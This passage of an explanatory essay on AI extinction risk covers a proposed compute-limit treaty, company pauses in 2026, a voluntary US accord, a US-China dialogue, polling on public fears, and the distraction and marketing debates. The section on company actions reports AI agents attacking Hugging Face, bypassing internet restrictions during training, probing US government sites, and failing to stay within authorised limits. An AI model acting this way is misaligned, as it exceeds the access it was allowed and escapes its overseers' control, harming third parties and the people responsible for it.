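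The agreement would limit the computing used to train an AI system, measured in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Training with more than 10^24 operations would be illegal, and training with between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, took about four times the proposed maximum. Inspectors would also track specialised AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

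Computing limits would not be enough, because better methods could let developers build a more capable system with the same number of operations. The coalition would therefore also restrict some kinds of research. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would deprive people of useful technology, give up America's lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They also admit that nobody knows how much computing makes a system dangerous, and that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

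A government could reject this plan and still take extinction seriously if it thought the risk was much lower than 10% or that gentler measures would work. But the plan is a useful comparison, and no government has adopted anything close to it.

### What companies and governments have done

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. In August, OpenAI paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its report *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended some riskier training for several weeks, according to its August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

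OpenAI paused more work in September. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent that had bypassed internet restrictions during training, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government sites. Reuters reported that OpenAI then shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

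These steps were responses to break-ins, weak restrictions and dangerous hacking skills, rather than to the risk of extinction. They are still relevant to that risk, since a company that can't keep a test agent inside its limits would have even more trouble with a more capable one. But a company would have good reasons to stop its software from attacking other businesses even if it thought the chance of extinction was zero.

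Other decisions went the opposite way. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy and dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Seven months later, Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

Someone who sincerely believes in the danger could support both decisions. Suppose five companies are racing, and their leaders all put the risk of catastrophe at 20%. If one company stops, the risk falls only to 19%, because the other four carry on. If all five stop, it falls to 2%. A leader who believes these invented figures might refuse to stop alone but be eager for a joint agreement. Scher and colleagues make a similar point about countries, and estimate that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught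 up. The same argument is convenient for a leader who just wants to keep going, so continued development doesn't show whether the warnings are sincere or false.

American competition law makes it harder for AI companies to slow down together. Kommersant points out that if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to slow down, it could look like collusion. A government could solve this problem by imposing the same rule on all of them.

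The US government chose a voluntary arrangement instead. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Nobody can enforce it in court, and the reported terms set no limit on how capable a system may be. Trump signed it 15 days after he called the extinction risk a hoax, so we can infer very little from his signature about whether he believes in that risk.

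After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, the US government said on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents and hold a continuing dialogue on AI, Axios reported. The US government called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The incident channel could be useful if a rogue agent attacked both countries, or if one country mistook such an attack for the other's work. The talks matter for extinction risk mainly because any worldwide limit on AI would need both governments' agreement, but they have announced no limit so far.

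### What does the public fear most?

In the summer of 2024, the research group Rethink Priorities asked British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) reports the answers of 1,452 people, weighted to match the adult population. Respondents typed their own answers instead of choosing from a list. An AI model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked the sorting by hand.

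The newest comparable poll is YouGov's American survey *The Rapture* (2025). Its 1,101 respondents could choose up to three causes from a list. The table shows the share of respondents who named each cause, not a probability of extinction.

| Cause | Britain 2024, no list | United States 2025, from a list | Place in Ord's ranking of these five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 35% | Joint third |
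| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 51% | Joint third |
| Pandemics | 37% | 26% | Second (engineered ones) |
| Asteroids (in Britain, all cosmic events) | 25% | 25% | Last |
| AI | 9% | 12% | First |

The public ranks the risks in almost the reverse of Ord's order. This is partly because people can picture a nuclear war, a hot summer or a pandemic more easily than an AI takeover. Many may also have answered as if the question were about a terrible disaster rather than human extinction. If so, their ranking is quite reasonable, because researchers also consider nuclear war and pandemics at least as likely as AI to kill many millions of people.

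The British figure for AI would probably have been higher if respondents had been given a list. When YouGov gave Britons one in 2023, about 17% chose AI, nearly twice the share who named it unprompted a year later. Elsey and Moss suggest that some people had never thought of AI as a cause of extinction but found it plausible when they saw it on a list. Others may have thought of it but worried about sounding silly. In the American poll, the extinction question came after ten questions about God, the Bible and the end of the world. This may have raised the share who chose a religious apocalypse, which was 14%, slightly more than chose AI.

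Both polls predate the warnings of 2026. Newer surveys ask about AI by itself and find much more concern, but the result depends heavily on the question:

| Question about AI, United States, 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Concerned that it could threaten human survival (September) | 73% |
| See at least a moderate risk that it will destroy humanity (September) | 63% |
| Think human extinction because of it is likely (May–June) | 27% |
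| Think its destruction of humanity is almost certain (September) | 17% |
| Count AI among their top two political issues (May–June) | 6% |

The 73% comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The 63% and the 17% come from a survey that the research firm Public First carried out for Politico from 13 to 15 September, while Coxon's and Amodei's warnings were in the news. The other two figures come from a poll of 3,008 registered voters reported in Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. One voter in four thought that AI was likely to cause extinction but did not rank it among their top two issues. This group made up more than nine in ten of the voters who thought AI was likely to cause extinction.

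That would be very strange if they all meant it literally. Some may have been thinking of a distant century or felt that voting would not help. Others were probably agreeing with a general feeling that AI is dangerous. "Moderate risk" is also hard to interpret, since it might mean 1% to one person and 30% to another.

People can rank AI below other dangers and still give it a high probability. In an earlier American survey that Elsey and Moss describe, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 15%, though the most common answer was about 1%. That median is three times the one AI Impacts found among AI researchers in 2023, even though the researchers answered a broader question. The public seems to give high probabilities to extinction from other causes too. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of Americans thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat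 likely to wipe out humanity. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment showed that such answers can fall a long way when people see examples of rare events, so these figures reflect mood more than considered beliefs.

Concern about AI ending humanity has changed most among American liberals. Between 2023 and September 2026, it rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely moved among conservatives, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Politico's poll found a smaller gap, with about 72% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 seeing at least a moderate risk, compared with 61% of Trump voters. In each group, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

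Concern was also high in France, where 62% saw at least a moderate risk, according to Clubic. About 48% wanted to suspend development of the most advanced models, while 33% wanted to continue. When the question mentioned international competition, 43% would let France fall behind for the sake of safer AI and 40% would not.

Americans want more caution about AI, but how much they want partly depends on the options pollsters offer. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten thought it very important for the government to keep it under human control. When Public First asked Americans to choose between a pause and carrying on, 48% chose a pause. But when Quinnipiac also offered a slowdown, 47% chose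 that, and only 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

In Britain, 37% of people wanted to pause development of the most powerful AI systems until stronger safeguards were in place, and 18% wanted development to stop altogether, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. A larger share, 69%, supported regulation. People can support these measures for many reasons, including concern about their jobs, so the figures do not measure how many believe AI could cause human extinction.

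### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics of the warnings argue that public attention is limited, so journalists and politicians who focus on future superintelligence may neglect harms AI already causes, such as unfair decisions about who gets a job or a loan.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in all. Participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

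Polls show the same priorities. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that in early 2026, 41% of Americans were concerned that some technology would end the human race, while 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy. After the September warnings, Quinnipiac found that 52% of Americans worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. In the October poll, about as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control.

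This is good evidence against the claim that extinction talk makes the public forget about present harms. It is less useful for judging what happens in parliaments and research foundations, which Hoes and Gilardi did not study. Reading a few headlines takes little effort, so a person can easily worry about two dangers at once. But a foundation has a fixed budget and a parliamentary committee has limited days for hearings, so money or time spent on one danger is unavailable for the other. The study's participants also saw only a few headlines, not the months of coverage that followed in 2026.

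Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, replied to this criticism in the center's 2023 *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. He argued that governments and the industry had to address both malicious use and misinformation today and the possibility that future AI would threaten human existence. Some measures would help with both. An independent auditor, for instance, could check whether a system makes unfair decisions and whether it tries to escape its limits. Other work mainly helps with one or the other, and the critics are right that someone has to choose between them.

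### Is it marketing?

The Los Angeles Times asked in a 2023 headline whether the extinction statement was a marketing ploy. The suspicion is natural, because a company that calls its product dangerous is also telling investors that it is powerful. Warnings could also lead to rules that a large company can afford to follow but a small rival cannot. In 2026 the French company Mistral AI accused OpenAI and Anthropic of using recent safety incidents to promote rules that would stifle competition. Mistral competes with both, so it has commercial reasons to oppose such rules.

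The timing counts against the idea that marketing explains the whole worry. I. J. Good was writing about machines and human extinction in 1998, 17 years before OpenAI was founded. Marketing also can't easily explain why professors and disarmament experts signed the 2023 statement. According to NDTV, Coxon left Anthropic before his shares had fully vested, so he seems to have lost money by speaking out. Altman cited safety concerns as the reason OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, but a company can have several reasons for such a delay and may prefer to mention the most flattering one.

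If the warnings are advertising, they seem to put some customers off. In the British poll, almost one person in four said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings, though most of them had only cut back. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The warnings could still be advertising aimed at investors or governments.

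In a French survey, about 49% of respondents thought that AI company employees who warn of extinction sincerely believe in the danger, while 25% thought the warnings were marketing to make the companies' products look powerful. The share who thought they were marketing was higher, at 34%, among people aged 25 to 34. These answers measure trust, since the public has no special way of knowing what the employees believe.

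A possible motive should change how much weight a warning gets. Suppose you start with a 5% belief that the danger is serious. You think a company head would give a warning 90% of the time if it were serious and 60% of the time if it were not, because warnings are good for business. After hearing one, your belief should rise only to about 7%:

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 0.07

Now suppose an employee gives up money to deliver the same warning. You think this would happen 10% of the time if the danger were serious and 2% if it were not. Your belief that the danger is serious should then rise to about 21%. These figures are invented, but they show why a costly warning can count for more than a profitable one. They may also make a single resignation look too important, because large companies employ thousands of people and some would resign in alarm even if the danger were small.

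A company head may sincerely fear extinction and still prefer rules that suit the company, so the sincerity of the fear does not show that the rules are good. Mistral's complaint is worth checking against the details of each proposal. For example, a rule that applied only to the largest training runs would fall mainly on the companies asking for it, while expensive paperwork for every developer would do more to protect those companies from smaller competitors.
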